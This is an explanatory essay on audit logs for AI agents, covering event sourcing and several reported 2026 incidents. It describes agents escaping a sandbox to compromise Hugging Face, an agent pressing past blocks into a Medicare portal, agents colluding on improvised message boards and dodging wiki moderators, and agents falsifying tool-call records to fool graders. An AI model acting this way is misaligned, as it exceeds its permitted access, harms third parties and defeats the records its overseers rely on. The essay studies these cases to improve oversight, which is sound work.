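# Audit logging for AI agents: event-sourced designs and logging added afterwards

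## What does it take to reconstruct what an agent did?

An audit log is a record that lets someone later establish who did what, when, on what authority and with what result. Banks, hospitals and government agencies have kept such logs for decades, mostly of what employees and conventional programs do. AI agents make the job harder. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls over many steps. A tool call is a structured request to do something, such as run a command, edit a file, send a message or make a payment. No programmer specifies in advance which calls the agent will make. Mishra and Sharad (2026) point out in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that the same request can lead an agent through different tools in a different order from one run to the next. An investigator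 can therefore learn what happened in a particular run only from records of that run.

The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists among the harness's jobs deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when the run stops. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model an input made up of instructions, a list of tools and the user's message. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries out the call, appends the result to the input and sends the longer input back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of calls.

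The harness, then, is the obvious place to write a record, and also the obvious place for errors to enter it. The model's input also changes during a conversation. In Codex, each input normally contains the whole previous input with new material at the end, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the input with a much shorter list of items that stands in for it. From then on, the model works from different text than the user sees on screen.

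### A refund, step by step

Take an online shop whose support agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send email. A customer writes that order 1042 arrived broken.

1. The harness sends the model the shop's instructions, the list of tools and the customer's message. The model returns a call to look up order 1042.
2. The harness queries the order database and appends the result, a $40 purchase. The model returns a call for a $40 refund.
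3. The shop requires a person's approval for refunds, so the harness holds the call and shows it to a member of staff, who approves it.
4. The harness calls the payment service, which belongs to another company. The service moves the money and returns a reference number.
5. The harness appends the reference number. The model returns a call to email the customer, and the harness sends the email.
6. The model returns a short closing message with no tool call, and the run ends.

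That makes four model outputs, three tool calls and one human decision, spread across an order database, an approval screen, a payment service and a mail server. Suppose that three months later the shop's accountant asks why $40 left the account, and the employee does not remember approving anything.

### What the accountant needs to know

An accountant checking an agent's work needs a log detailed enough to show what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that merely appear in a log from actions that an auditor can recover. Its example is a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An entry reading "refund tool called", with no order number or amount, has the same defect.

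The order of events comes next, because the shop's rule requires approval before payment. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case with a similar rule, in which an agent may email documents to outsiders only with prior approval. For one email, the authorization server (the system that issues permissions) logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15. The order of these entries, together with the matching recipient and attachment, shows that the email had prior approval. The sequence should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that drafts an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the text and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log holds only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the first draft was approved or the agent rewrote it to get past a block.

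A reconstruction also has to identify which agent acted. The shop may run a dozen copies of its support agent under one payment account, and the payment service could identify only the account. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not publicly connect its own agents to it until July 20, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

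Ordinary logs are worst at showing whether an action was authorized. In Zhao's case, a second email carries a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface, but the authorization server holds no permission that covers it. The confirmation shows only a click from somebody's account, while the rule requires evidence that a person gave this agent permission to send this attachment to this address. Similarly, the shop's approval has to cover a $40 refund on order 1042, because approval for "a refund" is too vague.

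Mishra and Sharad prove that, in general, an investigator cannot work out from even a detailed log of actions which authority an agent was acting under. Ordinary logs record events, their attributes and the causal links between them, but not the delegation (the grant of authority from a person to an agent) that each event ran under. Two different assignments of events to delegations can therefore produce identical logs. In their example, an agent working under two delegations at once makes six reads and writes across Google Drive, Slack and Confluence. The six can be divided between the delegations by causal chain or by tool, and both divisions fit the log equally well. The proof assumes that no logged attribute encodes the delegation, which is true of most current logs. The remedy is to record the authority when the agent acts.

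The agent may have arrived at $40 because the database returned the wrong price, or because the customer's message contained text crafted to steer the agent (prompt injection). Telling these explanations apart requires a record of the exact input the model received, showing anything the harness shortened or left out. That input can also come from other agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, in the Hugging Face incident, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

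The same input can also produce different behaviour under a different model or different settings. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt templates and generation settings were in use, and who approved the rollout. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The shop would have to do the same kind of search if someone had since rewritten the agent's refund instructions.

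The last question is whether the money moved. The harness can log only what the payment service returned to it. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for internet standardisation, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user's side, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. The service's record then shows the request as it arrived, even if the agent reported something different.

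People disagree about whether to add the agent's reasons to this list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers log reasoning traces, including rejected plans, and TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* lists model reasoning among the required fields. Mishra and Sharad leave intent out. Keeping the reasoning text seems worthwhile if readers treat it as another model output and not as an established cause of the agent's actions. Human approval records have a similar limit because, as Zhao notes, they don't show what the approver understood.

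### Two log entries for one refund

Here is what an ordinary application might write at step 4:

```
2026-11-12T14:07:31Z payments-worker-2 support-agent: refund issued order=1042 amount=40.00 status=ok
```

By conventional standards this is a good line. The security catalogue of the US standards agency NIST, which FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces for cloud services that sell to the US government, requires audit records to establish six things: the type of event, when it occurred, where, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. The line covers all six. A fuller entry might look like this:

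```
{"time": "2026-11-12T14:07:31Z", "run": "r-88", "step": 5,
 "agent": "support-agent/3.2", "model": "model-2026-10", "config": "cfg-18",
 "input_sha256": "7c1e...90",
 "tool": "refund",
 "args": {"order": "1042", "amount": "40.00", "currency": "USD"},
 "approval": {"step": 4, "by": "staff:okafor", "grant": "g-311"},
 "result": {"status": "ok", "payment_ref": "rf-5520"}}
```

A log that can be used to reconstruct what an agent did resembles the sample in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), where one entry links a tool call to its session, its plan, the permission it used and the policy version that allowed it.

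| Question | Plain line | Fuller entry |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Refunded 40.00 on order 1042 | The same, with the exact arguments of the call |
| In what order? | A time, with no link to any approval | Step 5 of run r-88, one step after the approval |
| Which agent? | "support-agent", possibly one of many copies | Agent version and run |
| On whose authority? | No answer | A named employee and a grant number |
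| On the basis of what input? | No answer | A fingerprint that identifies the stored input |
| Under which model and configuration? | No answer | Both, by version |
| With what effect outside? | "ok", as the shop's software saw it | A reference number that the payment service can confirm |

Because of the gaps in the middle column, the accountant cannot tell whether the agent followed the approval rule. Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide compliance from the log, however many other events it holds. The fuller entry supplies the missing information, but it is still the harness's own account. Grant g-311 can help settle the question only if the authorization server also has a record of it.

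### Traces, monitoring and audit logs

Plenty of software already records what agents do, but mostly for readers other than the accountant. Developers use traces to find the step that failed. Platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse display a trace as a tree of model calls and tool calls, usually within a single application. If the trace of the refund is missing, the developer can often run the agent again on a test order instead, and nobody asks them to prove that the trace is genuine.

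Security analysts read a stream of events from many systems, which a security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers in one place. They would ignore a single $40 refund but look into four hundred in an hour. They need enough evidence to justify stepping in, and they need it quickly. Infosecurity Magazine describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which monitoring picked up unusual data leaving through the anonymity network Tor, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

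The reader of an audit log did not see the agent run, may be reading years later and may have no reason to trust whoever ran it. The log therefore has to withstand scrutiny from someone who doubts it. NIST's glossary describes an *audit trail* as a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events", from inception to results, and its *audit log* entry includes the phrase "documentary evidence".

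One file can serve all three readers, but keeping a trace does not make it an audit log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, found no mention of signing or other protection against tampering in the descriptions of the tracing systems it compares. Without such protection, a trace is only as trustworthy as the party holding it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. The survey also matches coarse, whole-run traces to audit and reserves parameter-level detail for safety enforcement. Coarse traces are not enough for a disputed refund, because the dispute is about whether the approval covered this amount on this order.

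### Integrity and completeness

Someone who doubts a log can question its integrity or its completeness. A log has integrity if its records have not changed since the harness wrote them. If an employee deletes the approval entry in December, the log loses its integrity. A log is complete if it contains everything that should be there. If the harness issued a second $40 refund through a code path with no logging, the log is incomplete even if every existing entry is exactly as written.

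Financial auditors have long distinguished completeness (whether every event was recorded) from occurrence (whether the recorded events happened), and Zhao borrows this distinction from their standard ISA 315. In the constructed email case, the agent's log has valid signatures and passes every check, but it lists three emails while the mail gateway shows four.

Dai and colleagues tested the same gap on real software. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent. Each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. Then they made the harness write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should have, because nobody had altered the entries after they were written.

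Records can also omit actions without any tampering. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, 19 of its 28 records from runs with GPT-5.5 lacked calls the model had made. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of these were SWE-agent's, so the rate reflects one program more than harnesses in general. The defective records should worry an auditor because they looked orderly, and the researchers caught them only by comparing them with a second log kept outside the harness.

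Products that advertise tamper-evident logs, in which later changes are detectable, generally offer integrity rather than completeness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly names completeness as a non-goal. The system protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all of them do. Completeness can only be judged against a list of what should be logged, so the NIST catalogue has organisations specify which types of event they log and explain why those types are adequate for investigating incidents later.

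### Two designs

Developers can produce the record in two broad ways. In the more common one, according to *The Log is the Agent* (2026), they build the agent around a chat loop, and the log is a by-product written alongside the real computation. This retrofitted logging can be thorough, but the agent does not depend on it. In event sourcing, the software records every change as an event in an append-only log and computes the agent's current state from that log. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a working toolkit for coding agents that uses this pattern and resumes an interrupted conversation by replaying its stored events. If a programmer deleted the line of code that logs approvals in a retrofitted refund agent, refunds would go out as before. In an event-sourced agent whose payment step reads its state from the log, a refund with no approval event would keep waiting for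 approval.

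## Why does a sandbox not provide that record?

The usual first safeguard for an agent is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its actions can reach. If the agent can do little harm, the thinking goes, nobody will need a detailed account of what it did. The online shop in the refund example could run its support agent in a container (a small, isolated computing environment that software can create and discard) connected only to the order database, the payment service and the mail server. The shop could then be fairly sure that the agent had never opened the payroll files.

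A sandbox's settings show what the agent could have done, but the accountant needs to know what it did, in what order and with whose approval. An approved $40 refund and an unapproved one use the same connection to the same payment service, so the sandbox lets both through.

Sandbox settings can occasionally settle a question by ruling an answer out. If the support agent had no connection to the payment service, the shop could argue that some other program or person must have issued the refund. But it would have to show that the restriction was in force that day. Infosecurity Magazine makes the same point about least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. A company may have the policy and still be unable to prove that the agent had only that access when an incident occurred. Proving it would require a dated log entry listing the agent's permissions.

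### Prevention and evidence in older security doctrine

Security engineers treated preventing misuse and recording it as separate jobs long before anyone built an AI agent. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it means showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. Testers had by then tried to get past the protections of many general-purpose systems and succeeded on all of them. Even systems designed with security as an important goal had flaws that let users bypass the restrictions. Such flaws tend to stay hidden because ordinary users have no reason to try the paths that they open. An organisation can therefore be wrongly confident in its sandbox and see no sign of the problem in daily use.

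Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed compromise recording, an idea from physical security. Some people had suggested that reliably recording a breach could replace more elaborate mechanisms for preventing one. For example, a thief can get at papers in a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock only by wrecking the cabinet, so the next person to use it will know. If the papers hold a battle plan, knowing may be enough, because the army can draw up another. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the idea carries over well to computers, where an intruder usually leaves no physical damage and a clever one can erase the stored records of the break-in.

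On that reasoning, a log can stand in for prevention only if it survives the intrusion and people can repair the loss once they know about it. The shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, or absorb the $40, but it cannot recall a leaked customer list.

The NIST security catalogue puts access control and auditing in separate families. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* lists 1,014 controls and enhancements in 20 families, including 131 in Access Control and 56 in Audit and Accountability. A company can satisfy every access-control requirement and still have to meet the audit requirements.

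The audit controls, as FedRAMP reproduces them, are written on the assumption that something will go wrong anyway. They require organisations to keep records long enough to support investigations after an incident, protect the records and logging tools from modification and deletion, and alert staff when logging fails. The strictest baseline also requires the records to be stored on a physically different system from the one they describe. An agent whose only log file is inside its own sandbox would fail that requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder's objection would also apply, because anyone who took over the sandbox would control the log too.

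### Harm through a channel the sandbox leaves open

A sandbox has to leave some channel open or the agent cannot do its job. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, which required web access. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and gained access to non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal had returned blocks and that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer".

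Government systems did not detect the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On September 10, twelve weeks after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later.

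According to the email, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. An investigator could not have worked out these actions from the limits on the agent, because web access allows many other actions as well, so the information had to come from a record of the run.

OpenAI also told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. The reliability of that claim depends on how complete OpenAI's record is, which the agency could not judge from an email. Defence Minister Richard Marles gave the claim some independent support, saying that the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use, with no individual claims or medical histories.

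The record should also include the failed attempt at the first institution, for the same reason it should include the blocked email draft in the earlier example. A log of only successful requests would begin at the Medicare portal and omit that attempt.

Infosecurity Magazine dates the access to June 18 and Information Age to June 19. Both are right, because it happened between four and five in the morning in eastern Australia, when it was still the previous day in Europe and America. The NIST catalogue avoids this confusion by requiring timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time or with a stated offset from it.

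### When agents get out of the sandbox

In the Australian case, the agent did damage using access OpenAI had given it. A month later, OpenAI's agents got past the limits on their access. The company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had launched tens of thousands of agents in containers without direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks its network controls were meant to address. So OpenAI had intended the sandbox to help record what the agents did as well as confine them.

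The report gives this sequence for 2026:

- **June 27:** A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **July 5:** After an outage, responders found evidence that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline and preserved its storage. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.
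- **July 8 to 13:** Agents in new runs reached the internet and, from July 11, compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **July 19:** Another alert led OpenAI to an ExploitGym run, with no sign yet of a connection to Hugging Face.
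- **July 20:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. It got in touch with Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them.
- **July 21:** OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights an exchange on July 20. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled because of it. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had also found OpenAI's package service and the same outside account. The agents were identified by matching evidence from both companies, which neither company's sandbox settings or access rules could have done.

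OpenAI had also made its agents hard to tell apart by designing many of its research workloads to share one credential for the package service. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence as the unit of accountability. Anyone reading records by credential would see those workloads as a single principal, however many agents used it.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on July 5 and 6, so the credential alone cannot explain why the company did not recognise its own agents until July 20. Another obstacle was that the package service does not separate different users' activity, according to a footnote in an outside investigation of the incident. The June alert may matter more, because responders understood then that agents were communicating through the service, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible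 for incident response did not see the significance of this.

Hugging Face had the opposite problem, with plenty of information about the actions but almost none about the actor. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) covers more than 17,000 recorded events but does not identify the model behind them. Staff could not read the log quickly enough, so they had AI agents read it. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

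*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes from the fuller reconstruction that Hugging Face published later. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters over roughly four and a half days, an average of one action every 22 seconds. The evidence came partly from Hugging Face's own platform logs and partly from logs on an outside code sandbox that the agents had taken over and were using as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the sandbox logs while trying to stop the intrusion.

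The figure of 17,600 therefore counts the actions that Hugging Face could recover, which may be fewer than the agents took. Recovering them also depended a good deal on luck, because the outside sandbox belonged to somebody else and Hugging Face did not control what it kept or for how long. If that machine had disappeared a few days earlier, the company would have had only its platform logs.

Investigators with different records also disagreed about the agents' motive. Hugging Face, which could see commands but not the models' reasoning, inferred that the agents wanted to steal the evaluation's solutions. OpenAI's report likewise describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. The outside researchers who read the agents' reasoning concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation scored them, since many were already convinced that their task was impossible. The three accounts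 do not conflict on what the agents did to Hugging Face. That may be enough for an accountant or a court, but a developer trying to prevent a repeat would want to know which account of the motive is right.

### What resets and gaps cost the investigators

Those outside researchers had better access than most investigators will get. Two worked at METR and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the models' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had improvised. It also answered their questions and supplied more data on request.

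The transcripts carried approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the researchers worked out a way to estimate them during their second visit. The missing timestamps matter little within one transcript, because the actions still appear in order. But hundreds of agents were passing each other tools and instructions, and only the times can establish which agent acted first. In the constructed email case, an approval preceded a delivery by four seconds, and estimated times would be a poor basis for deciding a dispute that close.

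Most transcripts also lacked a small amount of the agent's activity, partly because of container resets, and an unknown fraction appeared to stop too early. A reset replaces the container's contents with a clean copy so that one run cannot contaminate the next, but it also destroys any evidence the run left inside unless something has already copied it out. Incident response can also destroy evidence, even when it is sensible security practice. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines that it knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding a whole cluster. However, it preserved the package service's storage before the first clean-up on July 5, which shows that responders can clean up and still keep evidence if they make a copy first.

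The researchers measured the gaps by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it. The test works because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, but it cannot detect an action that left no message on the board. The missing activity may also not be a random sample, since losses from resets occur wherever containers happened to restart.

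The choice of transcripts also mattered. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Only on the third did they get the wider set, which included 1,196 transcripts selected because they mentioned the message board. They write that they significantly expanded and revised their report as a result of the later visits. For example, they had taken PHASEONE, a word that recurred in the agents' messages, for a stage in a collective project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had helped direct the work of hundreds of others.

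Individual transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues call the agents unreliable. The agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers noticed no case of it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected one. They also judged that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI help.

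Hugging Face had faced the same difficulty as a defender. In a passage that Willison quotes, it says that AI attackers increase, among other things, "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". When a log is too long for people to read, they have to trust the tool that summarises it. As a partial safeguard, the NIST catalogue requires tools that condense audit records to leave the original content and time order unaltered. A second investigator can then repeat the analysis with a different model, as long as someone has kept the originals and can pay for the new analysis.

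About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool-call records, all of them small tests as far as the researchers could tell. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts that the researchers received, but neither report establishes whether they do. Both statements also cover only the attempts that somebody noticed. According to both reports, the agents mainly wanted to fool automated graders and showed little or no interest in deceiving people. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that expects a grader to read its record has a motive to alter it. Even if the company holding the record is honest, a record that the agent can alter is weak evidence about that agent.

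### What a sandbox contributes to the log

A log can limit damage only if someone reads it in time and has the power to act. OpenAI received an alert on June 27, and its responders traced the activity to the right evaluation, but the run continued. In the Australian case, nearly eight weeks passed before a review of past runs found the breach. An organisation still needs barriers to prevent losses that nobody can undo.

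OpenAI's main answer to the incident is better barriers. It argues that with several overlapping, independent controls, the agents would have had to defeat all of them at once. It also reports that the safeguards on its commercial products, which it had switched off or left out for these evaluations, would have caught much of the behaviour. One of them is an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky tool calls before the harness carries them out. Because OpenAI had recordings of runs from the incident, it could test this claim by running the reviewer over them. It found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

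The records also helped explain why the agents looked for a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI compared the message board with its evaluation results and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A developer can use that finding to remove the broken tasks, and tighter confinement would not have produced it.

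Confinement helps logging in return. Suppose the shop gives its support agent no payment key and no network connection except to a gateway, a small program that holds the key and forwards approved requests. Every refund must then pass through the gateway, which can write an entry for each one. If the agent could also reach the payment service directly, the shop would have to find and instrument every route, and it could never be sure it had found them all. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system forbids everything not explicitly permitted, helps with logging as well as security because it leaves a short list of routes to record. OpenAI's containers similarly fetched software through internal services instead of contacting public sites, and when a task required web content, the request could go through a cache with central controls.

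The arrangement works only while every action passes through the component that records it, a condition called complete mediation. An agent that bypasses the gateway escapes both the restriction and the log at once. The log will then lack some entries, but a reader with no other record to compare it with will see nothing unusual. A sandbox and a log that depend on the same gateway are therefore less independent than they look. In July, Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion into its systems, using its own security data.

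### Posts that survived in a wiki's edit history

A third party's record of what agents did can be surprisingly good. In late August 2026, two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found that AI agents had used an old German-language wiki for programmers as a message board during May and June. Their site, collusion.wiki, presents about 18,000 posts. The agents appear to have been working on timed research questions, and their developers had given them read-only access to the internet. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The wiki's history holds thousands of edits.

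The wiki's moderators noticed the clutter and began to delete it. One agent worked out that they were deleting in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The wiki saved every edit of more than 64 characters, so the researchers could rebuild nearly all the deleted pages from the edit history. A few pages that the agents had used elsewhere are gone for good. The researchers needed neither OpenAI's permission nor access to its systems.

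The researchers' conclusions are limited because they had the agents' posts but not the reasoning behind them, and they do not know whether the agents were in training or under evaluation. The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI is circumstantial. Many agents gave themselves names such as OpenAIResearcher, and 98.5% of roughly 17,000 edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. OpenAI said that it could not meaningfully respond to findings it had not reviewed, and that the activity on the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which summarises a Reuters report. The researchers counted more than 3,700 self-chosen names. Because an agent could change its name at will, the wiki's history shows what was written under each name but not how many agents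 were writing.

Wikis keep old versions so that editors can undo mistakes and vandalism. Although nobody had designed this one as an audit log, it preserved evidence because it stored the changes as well as the result. Anyone with all the edits to a page can work out what it looked like at any moment, including just before a moderator deleted it, but the edits can't be recovered from the current page alone.

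## How does event sourcing produce the record?

Event sourcing stores the changes to a whole program's state, as the edit history did for the wiki's pages. The program computes its current state from these changes, so it can't work without the record.

### From ledgers to event logs

Accountants worked this way long before computers. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), a classic paper on databases, notes that accountants never alter the books. When they find a mistake, they mark it and add a compensating entry, so the books remain a complete history of the business.

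Early business computers followed the second rule, partly because of their hardware. Each run read the old master tape and a stack of punched cards holding the day's activity, then wrote a new master tape. Nobody changed the old tape, because writing a new one was easier. Disks let a program overwrite one record and leave the rest alone, and Gray wrote that performance had "seduced" most disk-based systems into updating their data in place. A program that does this keeps the current balance but loses the record of how it was reached.

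Many databases still write each change to a transaction log, so that after a crash they can rebuild their state from an older copy plus the log. Because the log is for recovery, a database can discard old parts of it once it has a newer copy of the data. Its entries also describe changes to rows and columns, so an accountant reading them would learn that a number went from 0 to 40 but not that an employee had approved a refund.

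Fowler's *Event Sourcing* (2005) presents the accountants' practice as a general pattern for business software. Its example is a program that tracks ships. A conventional version stores each ship's present port and overwrites it at every arrival. An event-sourced version also stores the arrivals and departures. Fowler concedes that this is a small gain by itself, since a log file would show where a ship had been just as well. The pattern's distinguishing feature is a guarantee that every change to the data starts from an event, so someone can discard the current data and recompute it from the stored events.

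The database designer Young makes the same point with a bank ledger in *CQRS Documents*. A customer who disputes the balance can check it by adding up the transactions, which would be impossible if the bank stored only the balance.

*Transcript of Greg Young's Talk at Code on the Beach 2014* (Young, 2021) describes a fraud at a betting business where Young once worked. Bets on the winners of six consecutive horse races stayed at the local site until the fourth race was over. A programmer with full access to the system placed a bet, waited for the first four results and then edited the stored bet to match them. The edited record looked like any other. Investigators became suspicious only because long shots won the last two races, leaving the fraudulent ticket almost the only winner in the world.

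In an event-sourced system, the change would have needed its own entry, provided that nobody could overwrite the old entries. To prevent overwriting, Young suggests disks that physically allow each part to be written only once. The pattern alone does not stop an administrator from editing the log file, and some event-sourced systems let their operators rewrite old events. Detecting such edits requires other tools, such as hash chains.

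### Commands, events and state

Event-sourced programs distinguish a command, a request to do something, from an event, a record that something happened. Young names commands in the imperative ("place sale") and events in the past tense ("sale completed"). A program may refuse a command, but refusing an event makes no sense because it has already happened. In an agent, the model's tool call is a command.

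An event-sourced version of the shop would handle the call for a $40 refund like this:

1. The harness reads the stored events for order 1042 and computes the order's current state.
2. It checks the command against that state. Has a person approved this amount? Has the shop already paid it?
3. If the check fails, it refuses the command.
4. If the check passes, it calls the payment service and appends an event with the result. (A crash between the call and the append would leave a payment with no record.)
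5. It computes the new state from the old state and the new event.

The last step has a simple mathematical form. Let S_0 be the empty state, e_n the nth event and f a function that takes a state and an event and returns the next state. Then

```
S_n = f(S_(n-1), e_n)
```

Programmers call this a fold. The program goes through the list from the beginning and combines each item with the result so far. For Young's bank ledger, f is addition. The account starts at zero, and entries of +10,000, −4,000, −3, −5 and +1,000 give a balance of 6,992.

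The function f must depend only on the previous state and the event. If f looked up the price of order 1042 in the order database, a rebuild in February could differ from one in November. f must also change nothing outside the program, or rebuilding the state would pay the refund again. To prevent this, Fowler puts a gateway between the program and each outside system and has it block outgoing calls during a replay.

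Young also explains why the log should hold events and not commands. Rules change, so a program that replayed the command "issue refund" under stricter rules might refuse a refund that the shop had paid. The event "refund paid" has the same meaning under any rules.

A textbook event-sourced program has no reason to store a refused command, because the command changes no state. This gap matters more for agents than for most business software. Auditors need the refusals, as the blocked email draft showed, so developers have to add an event type for them.

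### The refund as seven events

Each event needs a position in the sequence, a type, a time, the actor responsible, a pointer to the event that caused it and the data specific to its type. The approval might look like this:

```
{"stream": "order-1042", "seq": 4, "type": "RefundApproved",
 "time": "2026-11-12T14:07:02Z", "run": "r-88",
 "actor": "staff:okafor", "caused_by": 3,
 "data": {"amount": "40.00", "currency": "USD", "grant": "g-311"}}
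```

Suppose the harness needs to know four things about the order: its price, the status of any refund, the total paid out and whether the shop has told the customer. The function f could then be as short as this:

```
OrderLookedUp    ->  price = amount in the event
RefundProposed   ->  refund = proposed
RefundApproved   ->  refund = approved
RefundPaid       ->  refund = paid; total = total + amount
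CustomerEmailed  ->  told = yes
any other event  ->  no change
```

The starting state S_0 is (unknown, none, 0, no). Applying f to the seven events of the run gives the last column:

| n | Event | Data | Actor | Caused by | State S_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MessageReceived | The customer's message | Customer | None | (unknown, none, 0, no) |
| 2 | OrderLookedUp | 40.00 | Harness | 1 | (40, none, 0, no) |
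| 3 | RefundProposed | 40.00 | Support agent | 2 | (40, proposed, 0, no) |
| 4 | RefundApproved | 40.00, grant g-311 | Okafor | 3 | (40, approved, 0, no) |
| 5 | RefundPaid | 40.00, reference rf-5520 | Harness | 4 | (40, paid, 40, no) |
| 6 | CustomerEmailed | Text of the email | Harness | 5 | (40, paid, 40, yes) |
| 7 | RunEnded | Closing message | Support agent | 6 | (40, paid, 40, yes) |

Before paying, the harness checks the state for "approved", so a missing event 4 would hold up the refund. Three months later, the accountant can stop the fold after event 4 and see the state the harness acted on.

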